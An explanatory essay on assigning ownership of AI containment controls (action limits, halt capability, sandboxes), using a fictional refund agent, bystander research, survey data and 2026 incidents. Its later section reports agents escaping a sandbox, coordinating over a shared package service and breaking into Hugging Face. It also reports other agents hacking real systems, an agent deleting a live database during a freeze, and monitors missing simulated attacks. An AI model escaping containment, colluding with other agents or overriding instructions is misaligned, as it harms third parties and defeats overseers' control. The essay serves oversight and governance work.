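# Who should own AI containment controls inside an organisation

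## The three controls and what it means to own one

AI containment controls are technical measures that limit what an AI system can reach or do, or that stop it, regardless of what the system tries to do. Companies need them because they now give AI systems accounts, payment credentials and permission to run code. Three matter most in an ordinary company: enforced limits on what the system may do, a way to stop it, and an isolated environment that somebody keeps up to date. All three involve both engineering and decisions about money, law or customers, so several departments are involved in each. The owner of a control is the one person who answers for it when it fails.

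The systems in question are agents, which are AI systems that take actions through tools, accounts or code as well as producing text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes how an agent works as a loop. A language model plans a step, the software around it turns that plan into an action such as a database query, and the result goes back to the model, which plans again. Under the report's definition, a system without this loop is not an agent, so a program that sends a complaint to a language model and pastes the summary into a ticket would not count.

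The loop makes containment hard because nobody writes down the sequence of actions beforehand. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of things the agent's tools and permissions let it do, and autonomy is how far it can choose its own steps. Containment mostly limits the action-space, so a company can leave an agent free to choose its steps and still decide which systems those steps can touch.

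### An invented refund agent

In an invented example, a retailer's customer service department runs an agent that reads complaints, looks up orders and pays refunds. It may refund up to $200 per order without asking anyone. It issues 20 refunds a minute, averaging $50 each, so it pays out $1,000 a minute, or $60,000 an hour. It writes short scripts to compare order histories and work out partial refunds, and runs them in a sandbox.

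The retailer and its figures are fictional, but security agencies already worry about agents that do this kind of work. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, includes a scenario that ends with an intruder moving from a customer-support agent to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

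### Limits, stops and sandboxes

Purpose binding uses enforced permissions to restrict an agent to the task its deployer authorised. The retailer has purpose binding if the payment system rejects a $201 refund however the agent words the request. If the $200 limit appears only in the agent's written instructions and the account the agent uses will pay any amount, the retailer lacks this control.

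The term "purpose binding" appears in vendor writing such as *Your AI Agent Will Eventually Misbehave. Can You Stop It?*, a post by Kiteworks, which sells data-security software. The six agencies instead use the term "least privilege", an older security rule that an account should have only the access its task requires. To show what can happen without it, they describe an agent that installs software patches and has permission to write anywhere in the file system. When a malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, the agent does both because its permissions allow it.

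A payment system can enforce a limit perfectly and the limit can still be the wrong one. Nothing in a $200 ceiling per order prevents 20 undeserved refunds of $50 every minute. Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026), in *AI-GRACE*, propose a fuller specification, which they call an operating envelope. It sets out the permitted and prohibited actions, the accounts, data and tools in scope, how long the permission lasts, the resources the agent may use, and the conditions under which it must pass a case to a person or lose its access. For the refund agent, that would mean adding a limit on the total per hour or per day to the limit per order. (The proposal is a preprint, and its authors acknowledge that nobody has tested it empirically.)

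Halt capability is the tested ability to stop a running AI system and the authority to do so. The retailer has it if the engineer on night duty can revoke the agent's payment credential without first finding a vice-president to approve it, and if a recent drill showed that doing so stops refunds within a minute.

Companies can now buy the technical half as a product. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes an "Agent Kill Switch" from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, that targets the resources an agent needs to run. The design is sensible because it does not rely on the agent's cooperation. But no vendor can supply the second half of the definition, because the retailer has to decide whether the night engineer may press the button.

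A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that should keep an AI system away from other systems and the internet. NIST's *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, collects several official definitions, which share the requirement that software inside can use only the resources someone has authorised for it. The refund agent's sandbox works if it blocks a faulty script from opening the customer database. The retailer has no effective sandbox if that script runs on a server that also holds the customer records.

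"Sandbox currency" is not an established term. Here it means that a sandbox is still adequate given today's software flaws, connections and model capabilities. The retailer's sandbox is current if engineers repeat their escape tests before they switch the agent to a stronger model. If they tested the sandbox in January, connected a new delivery service in March, and have not checked it since, it is no longer current.

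A sandbox can become inadequate even if nobody changes it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors warn that outdated lists of permitted resources can give agents more access than anyone intended. *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adds that a tool hosted on someone else's servers can change its behaviour after a customer has approved it. Anthropic's engineers also report that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes around restrictions, including routes that nobody thought to forbid.

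### Controls that constrain and controls that observe

Many of the other safeguards that companies put around their agents only produce information. A log records what an agent did, a dashboard displays it, and a reviewer reads a sample of last week's decisions. None of these prevents an action. A simple way to tell the two kinds apart is to ask whether the safeguard would still limit the agent if nobody were looking, as the payment cap would.

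Written instructions to the agent fall on the weak side of this line, even though they look like rules. A commentary in SC Media, a security trade publication, distinguishes a prompt telling an agent to stay off the internet, which is an instruction, from a network that makes the connection impossible, which is a control. The standard example is from July 2025, when a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software by chatting with an AI, deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. Its user had told it eleven times, in capitals, to change nothing. Kiteworks, retelling Fortune's report, observes that nothing between the agent and the database enforced the freeze. Kiteworks sells that kind of enforcement, but IMDA, which does not, also advises blocking a tool at the system level rather than relying on asking the agent to avoid it.

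Human review is harder to classify. Kiteworks counts human checkpoints among the controls that observe, while IMDA lists human approval among the controls that limit. Both can be right, because it depends on when the human comes in. A reviewer who reads yesterday's refunds is observing. A rule that no refund above $100 goes out until a person clicks "approve" limits the agent, but how well it does so depends on how closely that person pays attention. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved roughly 93% of the permission requests they saw, and paid less attention to each one as the requests piled up. Some of those approvals were surely correct, so the figure doesn't measure error, but it does suggest that an approval step can become a formality while the organisation chart still shows it as a safeguard.

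Automated monitoring has its own gaps. Axios reports that Anthropic tested the monitoring for its Claude Opus 4.6 model with 40 simulated attacks. Over ten trials, the monitoring missed the same half of the attacks every time and caught only 8 every time. Anthropic designed these attacks for the test, so a crude everyday fault might well be easier to spot. Still, a company that relies only on this kind of monitoring has to expect it to miss some problems, and it needs someone able to stop the agent whenever the monitoring catches one.

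Observation is still necessary, because the night engineer will not stop the refund agent unless she learns that it is misbehaving. But it is a mistake to count monitoring as a way to stop an agent, and Kiteworks' own survey suggests that many companies have bought more tools for monitoring agents than for stopping them.

### What an owner needs

The accountable owner of a control is the one named person who answers for whether it works and has the authority and budget to fix it. The responsible team builds, runs or maintains the control day to day. The owner can be someone outside that team, in a different department.

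IMDA's framework gives an example of this separation from PwC Singapore, which built an agentic system that drafts sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" remains accountable for the system's responsible use and for having human oversight in place. A unit called the AI Factory designs and maintains the system, including its guardrails. A technology risk team advises on controls, and the staff who use the drafts check and approve them. These roles are clear, but they are assigned for the use case as a whole rather than for each control. If one guardrail failed, PwC would still have to decide whether the use case owner or the AI Factory was accountable for it. Cuneo and colleagues ask for every control to have an owner, recorded alongside its location, its dependencies and what happens when it fails.

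It is easy to put an owner's name in a record, but Nakash (2026) argues in *Who Owns AI Risk?* that ownership is real only when the owner has visibility, authority, budget and consequence. He calls an owner missing any of these a "fall guy". Nakash co-founded Reco, whose product finds the AI tools running inside a business, which may explain why he puts visibility first. He offers no data, but the argument holds up reasonably well when applied to the retailer.

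Suppose the retailer names its head of customer service as owner of the $200 limit. She needs information quickly, because if she relies on a daily report, a fault could run for a day and send out $1.44 million in refunds before she hears of it. She needs the authority to lower the limit even when another department wants it higher. She needs a budget, because changing the check inside the payment system takes the time of engineers who don't work for her. A failure also has to count against her in her appraisal or pay. Otherwise someone else bears the loss and is the owner in practice, even if the organisation chart names her.

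As Nakash notes, Article 26 of the EU's AI Act already requires companies that use high-risk AI systems to assign human oversight to people with the competence and authority to intervene. He reads this as two of his four conditions, which slightly overstates the match because competence is not on his list. It probably should be, since an owner who can't interpret any of the alerts is not much better off than one who doesn't receive them.

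### Which departments are involved

The corporate functions involved have fairly settled jobs. Security protects systems and data by setting baseline technical safeguards, attacking the company's own systems to find weaknesses, and responding to incidents. Compliance works out which laws, regulations and contracts apply and checks that the company keeps to them. An ethics function, where one exists, considers whether a use of AI is fair to the people it affects, and usually works through advice and review. The business functions, such as customer service or sales, want the agent, run the activity it is used in, and deal with its results. The board approves the company's direction and the risks it is willing to take, and holds executives to account, but it does not operate controls.

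Engineering builds and maintains most of the systems behind these controls, though discussions of AI governance often leave it out. IMDA's illustrative table of duties, by contrast, has rows for senior leaders, product teams, cybersecurity and users, but none for compliance or ethics.

At the retailer, every one of the three controls runs through at least three departments:

| Control | Customer service | Engineering | Security | Finance or compliance |
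|---|---|---|---|---|
| The $200 limit | Proposes the figure | Builds the check into the payment system | Issues the agent's credentials | Finance accepts the possible loss; compliance checks the refund rules against consumer law |
| The stop | Handles the waiting customers | Holds the command that cuts the agent off | Calls for a stop on signs of an attack | Finance sorts out half-finished refunds |
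| The sandbox | Asks for new data connections | Patches it and installs new models | Tests whether scripts can get out | Compliance needs records of what ran inside |

Ethics would join the first row if the agent turned out to refuse some groups of customers more often than others.

These departments can come into conflict even when each does its job properly. Anthropic had this problem with Cowork, a desktop agent that it isolated inside a virtual machine. Business customers' security teams asked why their monitoring software could not see inside, and the reason was the same isolation that contained the agent. Anthropic's remedy so far is to provide event logs that administrators retrieve afterwards, which it says is not the same as live monitoring. The retailer would face the same conflict over its refund agent's sandbox. Engineering would want the tightest isolation, security would want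 a live view and compliance would want a full record, so someone has to decide how much of each the company gets.

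## Why shared responsibility can leave a control unowned

If the retailer never names that person, its sandbox will still get some mixture of isolation, live monitoring and record-keeping, because engineering, security and compliance will each do the part they understand. All three work on the sandbox, but no single person answers for whether it holds, which makes it an unowned control. Researchers in political theory, social psychology and nuclear security have each explained how capable people end up in this position. They weren't writing about AI agents, so their explanations need some care when applied here.

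### Many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, he argued, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the results. He rejected the usual answers of blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the institution as a whole. The person at the top often knew nothing of the decision and could not have changed it, and blaming the institution treats an official who objected the same as one who pushed the decision through. Thompson wanted to judge each official by what they contributed, allowing for excuses such as ignorance or compulsion.

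The refund agent could produce the same problem in one night. Suppose it starts misreading a common complaint and pays undeserved refunds at its usual $60,000 an hour. By the time the morning shift arrives eight hours later, the retailer has lost $480,000. Customer service proposed the $200 ceiling on each refund because few orders cost more than that. Engineering built the check customer service asked for, and security issued a credential that could only pay refunds. Finance accepted the possible loss after multiplying $200 by the number of refunds human staff used to pay in a day. Each of these decisions is defensible, or nearly so. The agent also needed a cap on its total refunds, but no department proposed one because none had that job.

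Thompson was writing about blame after the event, whereas naming an owner helps beforehand. An owner who knows she will have to explain any large loss has a reason to ask whether the four decisions together produce a limit that works. Naming her would not settle who was at fault that night, and it might even make the inquiry less thorough if the retailer looked no further than her.

### Waiting for somebody else

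John Darley and Bibb Latané studied a related problem in an experiment published in 1968. Each participant, a New York University student, sat alone in a small room and talked over an intercom with what seemed to be other students about the difficulties of college life. The other voices were recordings. One of the supposed students then appeared to have a seizure and asked for help. The experimenters varied how many other people the participant believed were listening.

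Among participants who thought only they could hear the victim, 85% went for help before the seizure ended. The share fell to 62% with one other supposed bystander and 31% with four others. The average response time rose from 52 seconds to 166. Darley and Latané called this diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less obliged to act when others could act too. The intercom mattered because it kept participants from knowing whether anyone else had already gone for help. Many of those who stayed in their rooms were visibly upset, so indifference does not explain their behaviour.

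A victim may be about as likely to get help from a group as from one bystander, although these results are often taken to mean that a victim is worse off in a crowd. If five bystanders each had an independent 31% chance of reporting the seizure in time, the chance that at least one would report it is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%. That is almost the same as the figure for a lone bystander, because the extra people roughly make up for each person being much less likely to act.

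Later research is consistent with this. In a 2011 meta-analysis covering more than 7,700 participants, Peter Fischer and colleagues confirmed that people help less when others are present. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, perhaps because danger makes it obvious that something is wrong. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020) studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Lancaster and Cape Town. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten, and someone was more likely to intervene when more bystanders were present.

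For containment, this suggests that quiet faults deserve the most concern. If the refund agent is visibly emptying an account, some engineer will probably cut it off, whoever owns the stop control. An overdue sandbox test sets off no alarm, and each department can assume that another ran it. Nobody has repeated Darley and Latané's experiment with sandbox tests, and colleagues, unlike strangers on an intercom, can ask each other. But departments that keep separate task lists often can't see whether anyone else has acted, just as the participants couldn't.

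### Gaps between departments

Diffusion of responsibility requires several people who could all act, but at the boundary between two departments there may be nobody who thinks the task is theirs.

For example, customer service asked for the delivery service that the retailer connected in March, and engineering built the connection. Security's procedure requires escape tests only when a new model arrives, so the connection did not trigger them. Compliance keeps records of what runs inside the sandbox, which do not cover the new traffic to another company's server. Every department followed its procedure, but nobody retested the sandbox. More diligence would not have helped, because no department's procedure required a test in this case. Only someone responsible for ensuring that scripts cannot get out of the sandbox would have had a reason to notice that the test was missing.

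CPO Magazine's *AI Risk Has an Ownership Problem* describes security teams that can detect some uses of AI but cannot enforce a decision about them, and legal teams that write policy without seeing what the company is running. A single piece of work may involve an employee writing prompts, a developer connecting software and an outside vendor hosting the model, and the security team may never see any of it. The article is an opinion piece without cases or data, so it doesn't show how common these gaps are.

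### When an extra safeguard lowers safety

Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons, warned in 2004 that a natural response to such problems, adding another check, can backfire. He was writing about calls for more guards at nuclear facilities. Engineers duplicate parts because two pumps rarely fail at the same moment, but Sagan argued that duplicated people behave differently, for three reasons.

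Guards who know about each other may each relax, which is diffusion of responsibility again. Extra safeguards also make a system more complicated, so one hidden fault can defeat several of them at once. And managers who feel safer may take more risks, for example by running the plant harder. Sagan added that any new guard could turn out to be a thief. This risk applies to the refund agent too. Suppose all four departments receive a credential that can raise the $200 limit, and each credential has a 2% chance of being stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is then about 8%, compared with 2% for a single credential.

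If a person must approve every refund above $100, engineering may feel less need to make the payment check precise, and the approver may assume that the check has already removed anything suspicious. If both happen, the retailer has two safeguards that are each weaker than the original payment check.

Sagan showed that added safeguards can lower safety, but not that they usually do. Whether they do depends on how much each checker's attention drops when others are also checking and how often the checkers miss the same things, both of which can be quantified.

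### How many checkers are worth one owner

Suppose one owner would catch 90% of the sandbox faults that any department could find if it looked. Suppose also that if four departments shared the job, each would catch only 40%, because each would assume that the others were looking. If their lapses were independent, all four would miss a fault with probability 0.6⁴, or about 0.13, so together they would catch about 87%, slightly fewer than the single owner.

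So four half-attentive departments do slightly worse than one careful owner, but a small rise in their catch rates reverses the result. If each department catches 44%, together they match the owner. If each catches 50%, together they catch 94%, so sharing a check does not always weaken it.

Assuming independence is generous, because departments often read the same dashboard, trust the same supplier and get busy in the same week. Suppose that for one fault in four they all rely on the same information, so they all catch it or all miss it. Each department still catches 40% of faults, but the share caught by at least one of them falls to 75%. If they always relied on the same information, that share would fall to 40%, and three of the four departments would add nothing. For example, four departments that relied on alerts from Anthropic's monitoring would all have missed the same half of its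 simulated attacks.

| Who checks | Faults caught |
|---|---|
| One owner at 90% | 90% |
| Four departments at 40%, independent lapses | 87% |
| Four departments at 40%, sharing one source of information for a quarter of faults | 75% |
| Four departments at 50%, independent lapses | 94% |
| One owner at 90% plus three departments at 40%, independent lapses | 98% |
| The same group after the owner relaxes to 50% | 89% |

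The last two rows matter most for a company deciding how to assign responsibility. Keeping the owner and adding three ordinary departments raises the rate to 98%. The final row shows what Sagan warned about. If the owner sees the extra help and relaxes until her own rate is 50%, the group catches slightly less than she used to catch alone. But her rate has to fall a long way, to below about 54%, before the extra departments leave the retailer worse off, at least while the lapses stay independent.

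All these rates are invented, and the formula leaves out two of the problems above. It assumes every department looks in the right place. If one fault in ten lies in a gap that no department checks, the 87% becomes 78%. It also counts a fault as dealt with once somebody notices it. Someone still has to spend money or interrupt customers to fix it, and four departments can all notice a fault and each leave the fixing to another.

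### What companies say about who answers

Several organisations surveyed companies about ownership in 2025 and 2026. Their published figures are more about related questions, such as who is responsible for harm or breaches, than about whether one person is accountable for each containment control.

ISACA (2026), a professional association that sells training and credentials in IT audit and security, polled more than 3,400 people working in audit, governance, security and privacy. It asked who would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused harm or a serious error in their organisation. The board or executives came first with 28%, followed by the chief information or technology officer with 18% and the chief information security officer (CISO), who runs the security function, with 13%. Another 20% did not know.

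The respondents work for different employers, so their answers could be spread this way even if everyone inside each company agreed. Only the 20% who didn't know are direct evidence of unclear ownership, and some of them may work at companies where other people do know. ISACA's *Most organisations cannot say how quickly they could halt an AI system* (2026) reports the same 20% among the poll's 681 European respondents, although 38% of them named the board or an executive.

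Fastly, a cloud company that sells security products, commissioned an online survey of 2,000 IT decision-makers at large organisations, which Sapio Research ran in late 2025. According to Lehtinen-Vela's post on Fastly's blog, *The AI Speed Tax*, 73% said the CISO is ultimately responsible when a breach occurs. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that 43% of respondents in Fastly's research said ownership is clear and 43% said it is not.

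Since 73% of respondents named the CISO as ultimately responsible but only 43% called ownership clear, at least 30% named the CISO without calling ownership clear. One likely reason is that several teams share the work. IT operations help to manage incidents at 69% of the organisations, and cybersecurity teams do at 64%. The questions were about breaches and the response to them, so a company could be confused about those and still know exactly who maintains its sandbox. In an earlier edition, Fastly reported that 36% had clearly defined roles and 46% were unclear about who holds ultimate responsibility. The change might reflect slow improvement or just different wording.

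HiddenLayer (2026), a company that sells AI security software, surveyed 250 IT and security leaders and reported that 73% of organisations have internal conflict over who owns AI security controls. (This figure is unrelated to Fastly's 73%.) Its press release does not give the survey question. The web page for the same report, HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026), credits the research to more than 500 security professionals and does not explain the difference. For the previous edition, HiddenLayer reported that 76% had "ongoing internal debate" about which teams should control AI security. If the company asked the same question both times, the newer release uses a stronger word for a slightly smaller number. Departments that argue about a control may also be on their way to settling who owns it, and a company where nobody has raised the matter could be in more danger.

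*AI Agents Are Reaching Data No One Approved* (2026), a post by the data-security vendor Kiteworks, reports two further surveys. 1Password, which sells password and access management, asked 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US companies who should be held accountable when an agent causes harm. About 65% wanted someone other than the person currently held accountable. That wording implies that their companies already hold someone accountable, so these respondents disagree with the choice of person. Okta, which sells identity software, surveyed 306 security executives and found that 20% leave managing agents to individual teams without a consistent company policy. This finding comes closest to the gaps described above, though an individual team may have a clear owner for its own agent.

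### Whether the controls exist

In ISACA's poll, 56% of respondents did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. Another 32% believed it would take an hour or less, and 7% said longer. At the refund agent's rate, an hour costs $60,000, so even a shutdown within that time could leave a large loss. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) also reports that 39% did not know whether a documented shutdown process existed, and only 12% said their organisation had one and tested it regularly.

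The large "don't know" shares are ambiguous, because a privacy specialist may not know how fast the operations team can cut off an agent, even if the team can do it in a minute. ISACA measured only what respondents knew, so finding out what their companies can do would take a drill. Still, a privacy specialist may be the first to notice an agent leaking customer data, so it matters whether she knows whom to call.

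Kiteworks asked about the controls more directly in two surveys. In late 2025, it surveyed 225 leaders and found that 63% lacked purpose binding, 60% lacked a way to terminate a misbehaving agent and 55% could not isolate one from the network. In spring 2026, it surveyed 459 security, compliance and technology professionals. Its *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report* (2026) found that only 26% of organisations had purpose binding, 30% had a documented ability to terminate an agent and 21% had an automated one. Kiteworks concludes that the gap in containment had widened.

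That conclusion is doubtful. In the first survey, 58% had continuous monitoring and 59% had human checkpoints. In the second, 31% had behavioural monitoring and 30% had human review of high-risk actions. Companies are very unlikely to have dismantled half their monitoring in about six months. Kiteworks much more likely asked different people somewhat different questions, in which case the fall in containment controls may not be real either.

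The second survey may also understate how common these controls are among organisations that use AI. Kiteworks generally gives its percentages as shares of all 459 organisations, but only 64% had deployed AI, and the rest had no agents to restrict. If all the organisations with purpose binding were using AI, then 41% of AI users had it, which is still a minority but well above the reported 26%.

All of these findings are self-reported, according to Kiteworks' own report, although its blog post presents them as "measured" controls, in contrast to the self-reported confidence in other vendors' surveys. Asking a manager whether a control exists is probably better than asking how confident she feels, but nobody tested the controls. Kiteworks also discloses at least one impossible result, since 33% of organisations said they send logs of AI data access to a central system but only 29% said they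 produce any such logs. It treats both figures as upper bounds. Treating the purpose-binding figure the same way is sensible, since a respondent could easily count a written instruction to the agent as a restriction.

The sponsors mostly benefit when AI risks look serious. Kiteworks, HiddenLayer, Fastly, Okta and 1Password sell products for the problems they report, and ISACA announced its poll results alongside new AI credentials. This is a reason to expect alarming questions and headlines, though not to suspect invented data. People who agree to take a security survey are also not a random sample of companies, so the exact percentages should carry little weight. It is easier to believe that many organisations lack tested ways to stop an AI system, because ISACA and Kiteworks both found this with different questions and respondents.

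### Whether unclear ownership causes missing controls

The surveys don't show that unclear ownership leads to missing controls, which would make the case for naming owners much stronger. Kiteworks comes close to claiming this. It found that 39% of organisations add AI data governance to an existing job, such as the CISO's, and that 24% have a dedicated team, and it says this kind of fragmentation "predicts poor outcomes". But a CISO who takes on AI governance as an extra duty is still a named person, so the problem may be her lack of time rather than unclear ownership.

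Fastly found that 51% of companies that describe themselves as "AI-first" reported confusion over who owns incident response, against 23% of other companies. The AI-first companies also took an average of 6.8 months to recover from an incident, compared with 3.9 months for the others. The confusion may have slowed them down, but the two groups were probably recovering from quite different incidents. Attackers had directly exploited AI in the latest incident at 44% of the AI-first companies and only 6% of the others.

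The same difficulty affects the strongest correlation in Kiteworks' first survey. *Data Security and Compliance Risk* (2025) reports that organisations whose boards were not engaged on AI governance scored 26 to 28 points lower on every measure of AI maturity. A company with money, good managers and a concerned regulator may well have an engaged board, clear owners and working controls without any of these causing the others. Causation could also run from controls to owners, because a company that buys a tool for stopping agents soon has to decide who may use it.

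These surveys asked people about their own employers at a single point in time. Better evidence would come from having outsiders test the same companies' controls before and after the companies named owners. The argument for a single owner therefore rests mainly on the mechanisms and the arithmetic, while the surveys are evidence that confusion and untested controls are common enough to be worth fixing.

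### The case for sharing

The best argument for shared responsibility is that no department knows enough to run these controls alone. Security staff know how a script might break out of the sandbox, while engineers know which patch would stop refunds from working. Finance can estimate a tolerable loss, and compliance knows how quickly the law requires the retailer to refund a customer. A head of customer service who set the refund limit without asking any of them would probably set it badly. She would also have an incentive to set it high, since generous refunds make her department look good.

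Some people also conclude that accountability itself should be shared. Marshall Erwin, Fastly's CISO, told Fortune (2025) that when something goes wrong, accountability should be spread among the business units. At his company, either the chief product officer or the engineering leader decides whether to spend money on a cyber risk, and Erwin advises them. He objects to holding one person accountable for a risk if that person does not fully own the decision and the resources to deal with it.

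Erwin has an obvious interest in the question, but his objection is a sound argument against naming the wrong person. It does not show that nobody should be named, and by his own account Fastly has an executive who makes the final decision on each risk. A risk would be left without an owner if the chief product officer and the engineering leader each thought it was the other's to decide.

Companies can share the work and still have one person answer for it. *Cybersecurity at AI Speed Requires Synchronization*, by the consultancy BCG, describes product and business teams working within limits that the security team defines. The CISO sets the overall framework and can hold the other teams to account for following it. BCG is describing companies that do well, so its account is better evidence that the arrangement can work than that it causes success. Infosecurity Magazine also cites Fastly's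 finding that 62% of respondents think shared responsibility improves response times. They may be right, but this is compatible with having a single owner, because people can respond to an incident together under one person's direction.

Sharing responsibility also protects a company when the control's owner is absent or makes mistakes. The careful owner in the arithmetic still missed one fault in ten, and three ordinary departments caught most of what she missed. If the control's owner at the retailer goes on holiday or resigns, only those departments are left to catch faults until a deputy or successor takes over, and they will again assume that somebody else is checking.

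## What the 2026 agent incidents show about ownership

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble more than six weeks earlier. Anthropic and Google have also acknowledged that their agents entered real organisations' systems during tests that year. These cases can be used to test the argument for naming one owner, although most of the public evidence comes from the companies themselves.

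### What OpenAI's staff saw and decided

The OpenAI agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do without them, and relied on the sandbox to keep the agents off the internet. The agents could still fetch software packages from an internal service that many research jobs shared. OpenAI's August technical report gives dates for the main misuses of this service and for the staff's responses.

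Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the package service to exchange notes with other agents. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without OpenAI's permission. OpenAI describes no action in response.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and also noticed the message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents had taken administrator-level control of the package service the day before, but responders did not discover this until 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had knocked the service offline. They then shut it down, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw they had found. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

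OpenAI's agents reached the internet again on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs only on 19 July, about five and a half hours after a new alert about its own systems. On 20 July it compared evidence with Hugging Face and connected its agents to the break-in.

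| Date | Who at OpenAI had the information | Who could have stopped the work |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team that OpenAI does not name | OpenAI does not say |
| 27 June | Responders, who had seen the message board | On-call staff gave advice; OpenAI does not say who decided |
| 5 July | Responders, who had found the takeover | The responders, who shut the package service down |
| 7 July | Some responders knew of the message board, but the leaders of incident response did not grasp its significance | Whoever approved the restart, whom OpenAI does not name |
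| 11–13 July | Nobody, on OpenAI's account | OpenAI does not say |
| 19–20 July | Responders, after the new alert | The responders, who began stopping the runs |

The best evidence of an ownership problem comes from the days between 27 June and 7 July. Responders had identified the message board eight days before the takeover came to light, but OpenAI says the leaders of incident response were aware of neither the board nor its significance during the repairs. Whoever approved the restart needed to know about the board, because fixing one flaw helps less if agents can tell each other about the next one. A single owner of the sandbox who had received the reports from May and June would have known about it.

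The advice given on 27 June is harder to interpret. If the on-call staff had the authority to stop the run, they owned that decision and made a bad call. If they could only advise, someone else decided, perhaps someone waiting for the test results. OpenAI doesn't give the staff's reasons. A hacking test normally produces suspicious-looking activity, so they may have mistaken signs of an escape for signs that the test was working.

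These explanations call for different remedies. A company whose containment owner misjudged the situation needs a stricter rule about when to stop, while a company without a containment owner needs to appoint one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI published none of its employees' reasoning, and without that reasoning outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

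Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI puts it more mildly, conceding that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also promises clearer ownership and decision rights for such incidents. OpenAI may have found that unclear ownership was a cause, or it may just consider clear ownership good practice.

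Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. The published chronology lists the signals that turned out to matter, but OpenAI doesn't say how many similar alerts its staff investigated in those weeks were false alarms. If there were dozens, letting the run continue on 27 June was a more understandable mistake.

### What outsiders have been able to check

OpenAI invited in investigators from METR, an independent AI safety research organisation, and Redwood Research, which also works on AI safety. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the investigators published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report.

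*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board after the restart and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI launched more sets of agents on 10 and 11 July, while this was happening. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, took no payment, reviewed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and spoke in some depth with nine researchers.

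But they were studying the agents' conduct, not the staff's. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI also set the period to be studied, which began on 26 June, so the May sighting was out of scope. The 27 June decision fell within that period, but none of the seven agreed questions covered it.

Even the findings about the agents have limits. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although the investigators say that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. The investigators could not query the model behind most of the attack. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. They caught several of its errors and expect that others remain. Their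 work is still good evidence of how the attacking agents behaved, but it doesn't establish who at OpenAI should have stopped them.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, so more details may come out in court. He alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested dangerous models without proper oversight. Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he objects to, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appears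 to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

No court has ruled on these allegations. Bonta blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, which competes with unclear ownership as an explanation. A company could name an owner for every control and still keep its tests running if everyone understood that the results took priority. Internal documents or testimony, if the case produces them, might show which explanation fits the decisions of 27 June and 7 July.

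The suit also suggests that at most about a third of OpenAI's agent incidents are public. Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese report that cites NBC News, relays the complaint's claim that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made 27 of them public. If that is right, outsiders don't know whether unclear ownership played a larger or smaller part in the rest.

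### When another company runs the sandbox

At OpenAI, the agents got past a barrier inside the company. In the Anthropic and Google cases, outside organisations provided the test environments, and the barrier to the internet was missing from the start. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) compares all three cases, relying on press reports and Anthropic's own posts for the Anthropic and Google cases.

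Anthropic was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment that a third party had misconfigured. The models' instructions described an offline simulation, but the environment had a live internet connection, and some models broke into real systems. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test sessions and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. In September it disclosed a fourth, from January, which it had missed because the review left out some sessions.

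Either company could have checked the connection before testing began. Anthropic relied on the isolation and the third party ran the environment, so each had some reason to think the check was the other's job. Raftari does not establish whether they thought so. He recommends that contracts between AI developers and outside evaluators require someone to validate the environment before each test.

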